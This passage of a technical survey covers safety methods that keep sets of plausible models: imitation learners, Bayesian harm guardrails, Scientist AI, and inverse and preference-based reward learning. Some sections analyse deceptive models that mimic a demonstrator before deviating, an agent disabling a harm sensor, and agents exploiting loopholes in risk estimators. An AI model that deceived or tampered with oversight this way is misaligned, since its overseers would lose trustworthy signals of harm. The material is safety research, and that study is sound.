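The designer of the travel agency could count the models and work out the correct one's prior. In any finite pool, setting α to δ times the smallest prior is safe whichever model is correct. That rule can't be used for an infinite pool, which has no smallest prior. One pool that Cohen and colleagues suggest contains every program that computes a policy, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior. If the shortest program that matches the demonstrator has 1,000 bits, its prior is around 10⁻³⁰¹, but the designer doesn't know the length. Cohen and colleagues say they cannot offer general guidance on estimating it.

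If α is too low, the imitator asks more questions than necessary. If α is higher than the correct model's prior, the guarantee fails without warning. The correct model may be outside the set from the start, and if the retained models agree with one another, the imitator stops asking and gets no further evidence that could restore the correct model to the set.

The Bayesian rule avoids the guess because it compares each model's posterior with its own prior. In an infinite pool, though, it can make the imitator keep asking the demonstrator forever. For example, the demonstrator might never vary, and the pool might contain, for every step k, a rival model that differs from the demonstrator only at step k. Each rival keeps its full weight until its step arrives, so the imitator has to ask every time. The fixed cut-off α prevents this by excluding rivals whose weight is too small, but it can also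 exclude a correct model with a small prior.

As a partial remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest having the demonstrator choose every action for the first N steps and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half the weight at each step is on models that mispredict the action, the correct model's weight doubles each time, growing about a millionfold in 20 steps. The designer still can't tell what that weight is without knowing which model is correct, and rivals that make the same predictions as the correct model for the first N steps lose no weight relative to it.

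The discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), the forum post in which Cohen announced the result, focused mainly on such rivals. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described N models of which one is correct and each of the others is wrong about just one decision, a different one for each model. Each question eliminates only one rival, so the number of questions grows in proportion to N, or one over the correct model's prior. Christiano thought this prior was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

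Cohen replied that most rivals would fail early, so the important quantity is the ratio of the deliberately deceptive models' weight to the correct model's. Cohen expected the correct model to be simpler, because a deceptive one has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano disagreed, and pointed out that if the correct model took just 100 more bits to specify, the ratio could be 2¹⁰⁰.

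Evan Hubinger, another commenter, suggested that deceptive models might copy the demonstrator perfectly until the correct model had dropped out, and then all deviate at once. Cohen replied with the property proved above, that one over the correct model's posterior doesn't rise in expectation, so deceptive models can't push the correct model out by copying the demonstrator. If α is low enough, the correct model stays in the set, and the remaining drawback is the number of questions the imitator asks.

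Vanessa Kosoy proposed a less demanding rule in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. It assumes that the dangerous models have a total prior of at most ε and that the correct model has a prior of at least a known value d. With two possible actions and deterministic models, the system queries the demonstrator only if the total priors of the models predicting each action differ by at most ε. This takes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/d queries, or about nine when ε = 5% and d = 1%. The rule requires two guesses about the prior instead of one, and Christiano thought that ε/d might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

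Hubinger also doubted that the method could transfer to neural networks, because training usually produces one model rather than a ranked pool. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking the person when the networks disagree. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. If so, their agreement would be poor evidence that any of them is correct.

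## A guardrail that heeds the most cautious surviving theory

A retained set can also protect people from an agent that doesn't imitate anyone. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a program that checks each action before an agent takes it and blocks those too likely to cause harm.

Each candidate is a theory of how the world works that predicts the data and gives every proposed action a probability of harm. Theories can differ about what an action will do and about what counts as harm, so the candidates can include several interpretations of the same safety rule. Nobody has to define harm formally, but some source must supply data relevant to it, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that source to future work.

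They compare the pool to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right. If the committee votes, it may outvote the correct member and approve a harmful action. But the committee's highest estimate of harm is never lower than the correct member's. When the theories are not equally plausible, the guardrail also has to decide which ones to keep.

Suppose 100 theories started with equal weight, and three of them now hold nearly all of it:

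| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the action causes harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| B | 9.9% | 1% | 0.099% |
| C | 0.1% | 60% | 0.060% |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.25%. A guardrail that blocks actions with an average risk above 5% would allow this one. If the guardrail instead uses the imitator's retained set with α = 0.0005, theory C is still in the set, and its 60% risk estimate is enough to block the action.

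### Two bounds on the true risk

Bengio and colleagues prove one bound for independent data, where every observation comes from the same distribution whatever happened before. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. After enough data, the estimate is at least as high as the true risk:

1. With independent data, the true theory's posterior tends to 1, so from some point on it is the most probable theory.
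2. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's product.
3. The chosen theory's posterior is no larger than the true theory's, so its harm probability must be at least as large.

The weakness is in step 1, because nobody knows when that point comes. In the example, the guardrail picks theory B and estimates the risk at 1%. If theory C is correct, that estimate is 60 times too low, and nothing in the calculation shows the error. The wait can be very long if a rival makes nearly the same predictions as the true theory. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for an agent that chooses its actions based on earlier results.

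The bound for dependent data holds from the start. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the highest harm probability in the retained set. This follows from the earlier result that, with that probability, the imitator's retained set keeps the correct model for the whole run.

The bound covers every possible action at once, so it needs no correction for the number of actions the agent considers. As long as the true theory is in the set, the guardrail won't underestimate any plan's risk, even if the agent searches through a million plans for an exception.

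Using only the retained theories makes the bound more precise. Bengio and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that uses all the theories, dividing the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior. In the example with δ = 5%, that gives 0.099% / 0.05%, or 198%, which is uninformative because a risk can't exceed 100%.

Any other confidence sequence for the theories would also work, because the set only has to keep the true theory. A designer could use the sets from likelihood mixing, which stay valid when the learner can only approximate the posterior.

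The guarantee limits the risk of each action, but the risks add up. Over n actions, the total probability of harm is at most δ plus n times the limit per action. With δ = 5% and a limit of 1%, this bound reaches 100% after 95 actions.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Bengio notes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such toy settings allow exact Bayesian calculations.

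Each arm has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible hidden lists, all equally probable at the start. Each list defines a reward function, so the theories in this experiment are candidate objectives, although the evidence consists of rewards instead of a person's answers.

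If a single reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the best arm's average reward in a typical episode, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues intend this to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards but chooses partly at random. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

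The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several limits on the probability of an explosion. One of the four used the true theory, to show what perfect knowledge would achieve.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Near zero at low limits, frequent at a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Average over theories | None at low limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
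| Retained set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then reduced by early explosions |
| Retained set, middling α | Sometimes more than with averaging, sometimes fewer | Sometimes lower than with averaging, sometimes higher |
| Retained set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Largest product (the rule for independent data) | Few | Low |

Even a guardrail with perfect knowledge fails at a limit of 10% because the risks accumulate over an episode. If every pull had a 10% chance of an explosion, 93% of episodes would end in one.

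When α is 1, the retained set contains only the most probable theory, so the guardrail ignores all the others. Lowering α adds theories to the set, and the guardrail blocks more arms. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did no better overall than simple averaging, which lacks the guardrail's guarantee but is easier to compute.

To keep the chance of excluding the true theory below 5%, the theorem requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At the first pull, the retained set then contains all 1,024 theories, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. The explosion threshold is about 4.1. For an arm with four features, the probability of an explosion averages 7% over all the theories, but it is 45% if all four features add to the reward. With a limit of 10%, the averaging guardrail allows this arm, while the retained-set guardrail blocks every arm with more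 than two features. In 57% of episodes, all ten arms have more than two features, so the episode ends before the agent has pulled anything.

The theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The guardrail was useful at intermediate values of α, which are presumably well above that limit. In this experiment, a designer apparently could not have both the 5% guarantee and a useful agent.

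Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk, using an agent that pulled arms at random with no rejections or explosions. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem required. But when an arm's true probability of exploding was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it, and the overestimates came from less dangerous arms. A bound can hold most of the time and still fail for the actions that are most important to block.

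### Real harm and recorded harm

Suppose a sensor reports whether the agent has caused harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and a second predicts when the sensor records it. While the sensor works, the two theories make identical predictions about the data, so even perfectly accurate records leave the ratio of their posteriors equal to the ratio of their priors. If the agent disables the sensor, the new data fit the second theory better, and the first theory, which is correct, loses weight, perhaps dramatically.

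The theories do disagree in advance about a plan to disable the sensor. Under the recorded-harm theory, the plan is safe because the sensor will record nothing. The real-harm theory can treat tampering as a harm in itself. Suppose the recorded-harm theory has 99% of the weight and the real-harm theory has 1%. Averaging puts the plan's risk at no more than 1%, which passes a 5% limit, but a guardrail that keeps both theories and uses the higher risk estimate blocks the plan.

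The guardrail therefore has to keep both theories. Bengio and colleagues show that the probability of keeping both until the sensor first fails approaches 1 as α approaches zero. This protection covers only the first act of tampering, because the data after that no longer come from the process that the real-harm theory describes, and Ville's inequality no longer bounds the risk of ruling that theory out.

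An assistant that learns from ratings faces the same difficulty. The objectives "this person is satisfied" and "this person gives a high rating" predict the same ratings until someone or something corrupts the ratings. A rule that drops the less probable objective could remove the correct one even with no evidence against it.

### The price of listening to every theory

Adding a theory to the retained set can raise the highest estimate of harm but never lower it. Some simple theories predict harm from harmless actions and remain consistent with any amount of data. Blocking an action can also prolong uncertainty about whether it is safe, because a blocked action produces no evidence. Bengio and colleagues have no bound on how much the guardrail would hamper an agent, and they put this problem first in their list of open questions.

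As a plausible remedy, they suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. Suppose a false theory starts with the same weight as the true one and gives a harmless action a 50% chance of harm. Each time the mentor takes the action safely, the false theory's weight halves relative to the true theory's. With α = 0.00005, it leaves the set of surviving theories after 15 demonstrations. A false theory that gives the action only a 1% chance of harm takes nearly 1,000 demonstrations to remove, which matters if the guardrail's limit is below 1%. If a theory predicts harm only when the agent itself takes the action, the mentor's demonstrations don't count against it.

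Blocking is also safe only if doing nothing is safe. In the slot machine, ending an episode early loses some reward. A guardrail on a medical device or a moving car would need a fallback that is acceptable under every retained theory, and there may be none.

The estimate is also hard to compute, because finding the retained set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior, and the guardrail must then search that set for the most cautious theory before each action. A neural network that approximates these steps will make mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The theorem protects against a search through a million plans, but it assumes that the estimate is calculated exactly.

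### From the guardrail to Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make the guardrail one use of a larger proposal called Scientist AI. This is a system that explains data and answers questions with probabilities, but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. As a guardrail, it would check another AI's output in three steps:

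1. Generate plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. Estimate the probability that the output violates at least one of them.
3. Reject the output if that probability exceeds a threshold.

The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model to estimate bounds on worst-case outcomes. The longer-term plan is to train a system from scratch, to avoid the human-like goals that a model may pick up from imitating text.

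The proposal treats minority theories in two ways that can conflict. The system would average the probability of harm over all plausible explanations, so that it doesn't rely on just one. It would also reject an action even if only some sufficiently plausible interpretations imply that it is dangerous. But an interpretation with 1% of the weight adds at most one percentage point to the average, even if disaster is certain under it.

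The formal safety case that followed relies on the average. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have the guardrail estimate the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more. Here α limits added risk and does not determine which theories stay in a set.

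This scale measures relative changes when risks are small. Doubling a risk from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 adds 0.69 to the log-odds, while an increase from 40% to 50% adds 0.41. With α = 0.5, the guardrail would block the tiny increase and allow the large one. The risks from many permitted answers can also add up to a serious one, so the safety case separately assumes that the total stays acceptable under the ideal posterior.

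Its main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to let a harmful plan through, which is a different failure from wrongly eliminating a correct theory. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both factors should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and the training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

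The theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by the true theory. If the posterior gives too little weight to a correct warning, a predictor can match the posterior perfectly and still approve the harmful action. The 2024 bound was designed to catch that case, but it also blocks many harmless actions.

LawZero's statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. By April 2026, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Bengio, the nonprofit's scientific director, believed the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. According to Wiblin, critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are advancing so quickly.

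*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests a way to restore some of the earlier caution. The predictor would report a set of probabilities of harm instead of a single average, and the guardrail would base its decision on the highest. It could then release an answer, withhold it, or defer the decision.

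## Sets of reward functions learned from demonstrations and comparisons

The guardrail's theories cover both how the world works and what counts as harm. Other researchers keep sets of only reward functions, which they learn from a person's behaviour or from comparisons between outcomes.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The learner assumes that the expert's policy, or way of choosing actions, is optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more reward on average. The feasible reward set contains every reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal.

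### Why behaviour fits many rewards

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, describe an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or some bad vegetable soup, and always eats the muffin. The true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. Any reward function that rates the muffin at least as high as the other two is feasible, including one that gives the soup 0.99 and the cake −1. A constant reward is also feasible, because it makes every policy optimal. More demonstrations of the same choice would not rule out any of these reward functions.

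Tasks with several steps leave even more freedom. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a recipe that produces every feasible reward function, within limits on the size of the rewards:

1. Give each state any value at each step, and give the end of the task a value of zero.
2. Set the reward for each action to the value of the current state minus the expected value of the next one. The values cancel along the way, so every policy now earns the same total on average.
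3. Subtract any penalty, including zero, from the actions that the expert never takes.

The expert's behaviour determines which actions can carry a penalty, but not the size of the penalties or the values in the first step.

Demonstrations from less skilled people can narrow the set of feasible reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the analyst knows a limit on how far each of these people falls short of the expert. Suppose the expert takes one action and a weaker performer takes another, losing at most 0.1. The expert's action must then be better by between 0 and 0.1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this rules out 81% of the pairs of rewards that are consistent with the expert's choice alone. A constant reward function remains feasible because it makes the two actions equally good. If the assumed limit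 is too low, the true reward function may be ruled out.

The definition of feasibility also makes no allowance for mistakes, because it counts every action the expert ever takes as optimal, however rare. If the muffin lover once picks the soup by mistake, only reward functions that rate the soup as highly as the muffin are feasible, so the true one is ruled out.

### A nearby set can exclude the true reward

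Even with a perfect expert, the learner has to estimate where each action leads, so its estimate of the feasible set contains errors. Metelli and colleagues measure this error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. The distance between two reward functions is the largest difference between the rewards they assign to any state, action and step. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the Hausdorff distance is at most ε.

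They study a learner that can try any action in any state as often as it likes. With S states, A actions and H steps, the number of observations it needs in the hardest tasks grows as

(H³SA/ε²) × [log(1/δ) + S].

Sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, but the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. With 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the theorems put the number of observations needed between about 29,000 and 7 billion. Lowering δ to one in a million only doubles the lower figure.

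Even with this guarantee, the learner can exclude the true reward function. For example, suppose an expert turns down a sure reward of x for a gamble that yields y with probability 50% and nothing otherwise. This choice is optimal if x is at most 0.5y. If the learner estimates the probability at 49%, it keeps only reward functions with x at most 0.49y. This estimated set is only 0.01 away from the correct set, but it excludes the true rewards if they are x = 0.5 and y = 1. More data would not solve this, because the expert is exactly indifferent between the two options. Any estimate below 50% therefore excludes the true rewards, and about half of all estimates fall below 50% however many gambles the learner observes. If the expert clearly prefers the gamble, enough data makes exclusion unlikely.

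The set still contains a close neighbour of the true reward function, one that differs from it by at most ε in every reward. A policy's total reward over H steps therefore differs by at most Hε between the two functions, so a policy that is optimal for the neighbour loses at most 2Hε under the true rewards. In a task without an end, such as Van Roy's three-state world, the loss has no such limit. The learner also doesn't know which member of the set is the neighbour.

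Assumptions that narrow the feasible set can make its estimate more sensitive to errors. Suppose rewards depend only on the state a person reaches, and the expert picks an action that leads to a garden 51% of the time and a car park otherwise over one that leads to each half the time. The expert must like the garden at least as much as the car park. If the learner estimates the 51% as 49%, it concludes the reverse. Metelli and colleagues use a case like this to show that a tiny error in the probabilities can leave the estimated set far from the true one. They also show that requiring the expert's action to be better than the alternatives by a fixed margin can leave the estimated set empty.

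### An inner set and an outer set

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, give a guarantee about containment instead of closeness. Their learner has a fixed collection of recordings and cannot experiment, so it may have no data on where some actions lead. It therefore builds two sets of reward functions. The inner set contains those feasible under every choice of transition probabilities compatible with the recordings, and the outer set contains those feasible under at least one.

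The algorithm PIRLO allows for a margin of error around every estimated probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true feasible set contains PIRLO's inner set and lies within its outer set. A simpler version, IRLO, omits this margin and has no such guarantee with finite data.

In the gamble example, suppose the recordings show 49 wins in 100 gambles, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 39% to 59% for the probability of winning. The true reward function is in the outer set, which contains the reward functions with x at most 0.59y, but not in the inner set, which contains only those with x at most 0.39y.

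A cautious value learner should therefore eliminate only the reward functions outside the outer set, which corresponds to taking "this candidate is correct" as the null hypothesis. The inner set contains only reward functions that certainly explain the behaviour, so eliminating everything outside it would protect against keeping incorrect reward functions rather than against eliminating correct ones. The guarantee covers infinitely many reward functions without a correction for multiple tests, because the tests all use the same estimates of the expert's policy and the transition probabilities.

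The inner set is especially misleading when the recordings show only the expert. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward function in the set then gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts an unpleasant hour for healthy teeth, so their true reward function gives the visit less immediate reward than staying at home. The inner set excludes that function because the recordings never show what happens to people who stay at home. Adding recordings of other behaviour can prevent this error.

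An empty inner set and an outer set of all reward functions would satisfy the containment guarantee, so Lazzati and colleagues also require both sets to be accurate. The upper bound on the data PIRLO needs has an extra term that grows with the sixth power of the task's length. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using the two sets to sort reward functions proposed by other algorithms into feasible, infeasible and undecided, and they try this on highway driving data.

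### Scoring rewards instead of sorting them

Feasibility is a strict test. A reward function that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1 is almost right but fails because it rates the cake slightly above the muffin. In the paper with the muffin example, Lazzati and colleagues replace the test with a score, which is the most reward any policy could earn under the candidate minus what the expert's policy earns. The nearly correct function scores 0.01, while one that gives the soup 1 and the other two foods −1 scores 2.

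The learner keeps the candidates whose score is below a threshold. If all its estimated scores are within ε of the true ones, a threshold of ε keeps every feasible reward function, and anything else it keeps has a true score of at most 2ε. A higher threshold can allow for an expert who makes mistakes. In a class of problems with a simple linear structure, the number of expert observations needed to score candidates doesn't grow with the number of states, although the number needed to learn the feasible set still does.

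The score still doesn't show how much the expert likes food that the expert never eats. A function that assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the soup and −1 to the cake also scores 0.01. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing the soup-loving function's rewards by 1,000 cuts its score from 2 to 0.002. This is better than the nearly correct function's score, even though the soup-loving function still ranks the foods in the same wrong order. Lazzati and colleagues also offer a multiplicative version of the score.

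### Reward models close to the best fit

Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Asking the muffin lover to choose between cake and soup would settle a question that the muffins leave open. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner with a fixed dataset of N comparisons between trajectories, which are complete records of what happened in a task. Under a response model such as Bradley–Terry, the learner finds the reward function that makes the answers most probable, and keeps every other whose log likelihood is within a margin ζ of that best fit:

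log likelihood of r ≥ log likelihood of the best fit − ζ, with ζ = c × log(M/δ).

Here M is the number of reward functions in the pool and c is a constant. For an infinite pool, M is instead the number of small groups needed to cover all the pool's predictions to within about 1/N. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, log M grows roughly in proportion to d.

This method eliminates candidates by likelihood ratio. A gap of ζ in log likelihood means that the answers are e^ζ times as probable under the best fit as under the candidate. For a finite pool of M candidates, c = 1 is enough. By the union bound used in the Bonferroni correction, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the M − 1 rivals has a likelihood M/δ or more times that of the correct candidate. The best fit is either one of those rivals or the correct candidate, so the correct candidate's log likelihood is then within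 ln(M/δ) of the best fit's.

With 100 candidates and δ = 5%, the likelihood ratio must reach 2,000, so a rival again needs a lead of six answers. The factor of M corrects for choosing the rival after seeing the answers. Zhan and colleagues' general theorem doesn't give a value for c, so a designer with an infinite pool can't use it to calculate the margin.

### Planning for the least favourable reward

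Zhan and colleagues' learner then acts on the whole set. For each policy, it finds the surviving reward function under which the policy gains least over a reference policy, such as the one that produced the data. It chooses the policy for which this smallest gain is largest. Suppose two reward functions survive, and the gains are as follows:

| Policy | Gain under function 1 | Gain under function 2 | Worst case |
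|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bold change | 5 | −4 | −4 |

The learner makes the modest change. The reference policy always has a gain of zero, so the chosen policy's worst-case gain is never below zero. The learner therefore does at least as well as the reference policy, as long as the true reward function is in the set.

The learner must subtract the reference because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Suppose every reward in function 2 were 10 higher. Without the subtraction, the totals under function 2 would be 10, 11 and 6, all higher than those under function 1. The worst case would then always come from function 1, and the learner would make the bold change even though it does poorly under function 2.

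Zhan and colleagues also bound how far the learner falls short of any target policy. The shortfall is at most proportional to

C × κ × √[log(M/δ)/N].

C measures how poorly the data cover the target policy, and it can be very large when people compare whole trajectories. If the data contain the right action half the time at each of 20 independent steps, the full sequence of right actions appears in only about one trajectory in a million. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of the separate steps is not enough in general.

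The factor κ is large when some answers are nearly certain, because such answers carry little information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 22 if rewards can differ by up to 3, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10. The number of comparisons the bound requires grows with κ², so the wider range needs about a million times as many.

Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict limit on log likelihood with a penalty. Later work keeps the same structure. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the two-level optimization and the need for a reference policy. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds sets for both the person's preferences and the workings of the environment, and proves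 that its cautious estimate of a policy's value is below the true value.

A learner may not need a set of reward functions to perform well on average. Developers of language models usually add a penalty on the KL divergence between the model and a reference model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this penalty, a learner can act on just the best-fitting reward function. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy never makes a response more than e^η times as likely as the reference model does, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The learner's shortfall shrinks with more data at the same rate as with optimistic or pessimistic methods, and the learner performed about as well as they did in simulations.

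This approach uses the penalty in place of a surviving set of reward functions, and the amount of protection depends on η. At η = 1, a disastrous response can become at most 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, but at η = 10 the limit is about 22,000 times. The guarantee applies to average reward minus the penalty and does not bound the chance of discarding the true reward function. A learner that keeps only the best-fitting reward function discards the true one whenever another fits better.

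### Comparisons chosen along the way

Zhan and colleagues' theorem assumes that the pairs in the dataset are independent. For a finite pool of candidates, the margin of ln(M/δ) remains valid even if earlier answers influence later questions and the check is repeated, because the likelihood ratio of each other candidate to the correct one is an e-process.

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related guarantee for policies. Its learner starts with the set of policies consistent with an expert's demonstrations, then asks for comparisons one at a time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the optimal policy stays in the set in every round. The proof divides δ by twice the number of policies that always take the same action in a given state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million such policies, but the natural logarithm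 of that number is only about 14. *OPRIDE* (2026) also keeps a set of reward functions around the best fit and uses disagreements among them to choose the next comparison.

These results are hard to extend to large language models. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues describe valid inference as "largely open" when comparisons are adaptive, prompts are unevenly covered and annotators differ. Classical methods give confidence intervals for the scores of a fixed list of items, but a language model's reward function must score every possible response to every prompt, and the responses people compare change as the model is trained.

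Inference is more advanced for ranking whole models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines human comparisons with predicted ones, and lets both earlier outcomes and the predictions influence which models people compare next. It proves that the estimated scores are approximately normal in large samples and shows how to estimate their uncertainty. However, the method estimates one score per model rather than a reward for each response, and its large-sample approximation does not bound the chance of ever eliminating a correct candidate.

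The betting argument covers adaptive questions only if the response model is right for every annotator. Computing the set is a separate problem, because nobody can list every setting of a large neural network that fits the answers almost as well as the best one. Liu and colleagues describe two practical substitutes. Developers can train several reward models and average their scores, or subtract a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score. In an average, the other scores can outweigh a single correct warning, as can also happen in the guardrail. Subtracting uncertainty is closer to planning for the worst case, but the developer chooses the multiple, and it does not by itself give a level α for wrong elimination.

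Pairwise comparisons also cannot distinguish some candidates, however many people answer. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that these comparisons cannot identify correlations in people's preferences, but best-of-three choices can. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, all six rankings are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, so no likelihood ratio based on pairs can separate them. But when people choose the best of the three, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second population does.

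## How many questions elimination takes

When a question does separate two candidates, the cost of eliminating the wrong one depends on how much evidence the test requires and how much each answer supplies. At level α, the likelihood ratio of the correct rival to the wrong candidate has to reach 1/α, so its logarithm has to climb from zero to ln(1/α). Each answer raises it by the information per question on average. Elimination therefore takes about

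ln(1/α) / (information per question)

questions. In the running example, with α = 5%, that is 3.0/0.83, or 3.6. The ratio overshoots 20, so the true average is five questions, for a lead of three answers. In a pool of 100 where the assistant doesn't know which rival is correct, it is ten, for a lead of six.

These figures count only the questions on which the two candidates disagree. If they disagree on one question in ten, elimination takes 50 or 100 questions.

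A stricter level costs fairly little. At α = one in a million, a known rival needs a lead of ten answers, or about 17 questions. The level is 50,000 times stricter, but the number of questions only slightly more than triples. Unreliable answers cost far more, as the table shows for a known rival and α = 5%:

| Answers that follow the correct candidate | Information per question | ln(20) / information | True average |
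|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.65 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 60% | 0.081 | 37 | 40 |
| 51% | 0.0008 | 3,744 | 3,750 |

### Why no test is faster on average

A short argument shows that ln(1/α) divided by the information per question is a lower limit for every test that is sure to eliminate the wrong candidate eventually:

1. Suppose the wrong candidate were correct after all. The probability that the test would eliminate it equals the average of 1/(likelihood ratio at elimination), taken over answers that follow the rival.
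2. By Jensen's inequality, that average is at least exp(−L), where L is the average log likelihood ratio at elimination.
3. L is the average number of questions times the information per question.
4. The probability in step 1 can be at most α, so L must be at least ln(1/α).

The rule that requires a lead of three answers has a true error rate of 1/64, and ln(64)/0.83 is exactly five. No test with that error rate needs fewer questions on average.

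*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves the same limit for hypotheses that leave a quantity, such as the slip rate, unspecified. The limit then depends on the version of the hypothesis that gives the least information per question. For example, if a wrong candidate allows any slip rate from 20% to 40%, the version with a 40% slip rate is the hardest to rule out. It reduces the information per question from 0.83 to 0.33 and raises the minimum from 3.6 questions to about nine.

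A matching upper bound needs further conditions. In *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025) study bettors who divide their capital between two bets. They show that the average number of observations approaches the limit as α shrinks if the log winnings don't vary too much and the bettor's total log winnings stay close enough to those of the best fixed division. Questions with two possible answers meet the first condition if neither answer is ever certain.

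Both papers assume independent observations from one unchanging distribution, as if the assistant kept asking the same question. The four-step argument still works when the assistant varies its questions, as long as step 3 replaces the information per question with the most that any available question offers.

### Stopping early

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, chooses between two hypotheses and stops as soon as the likelihood ratio favours either one strongly enough. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same two error rates needs fewer observations on average. The alternative is to fix the number of questions in advance and go with the majority of the answers. With two candidates and a person who slips one time in five, the tests compare like this:

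| Test | Chance of choosing the wrong candidate | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 answers | 5.8% | 5 |
| Wald's test, lead of 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 |
| Majority of 9 answers | 2.0% | 9 |
| Wald's test, lead of 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 |

Wald's test needs little more than half as many questions because most runs end early. When we know which rival candidate to bet on, 51% of eliminations at a lead of three take only three questions, and about 7% take more than nine.

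The saving can disappear when the assistant doesn't know which rival is correct. Suppose a wrong candidate in a pool of 100 disagrees with the correct one on half the questions. A bet on the average of its rivals needs ten separating questions to eliminate it, or 20 questions in all. The fixed test from the first section also uses 20 questions, and eliminates such a candidate 92% of the time. With the sequential test, though, the assistant can continue until the candidate is eliminated.

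### Paying for an unknown alternative

An assistant may know which rival to bet on but not how much to bet. Buying the ticket that pays $4 or 25 cents is the same as keeping 25 cents of each dollar and betting the other 75 cents on the rival's answer, with a return of five times the bet if the person gives that answer. Betting 75% is best only if the person gives that answer 80% of the time.

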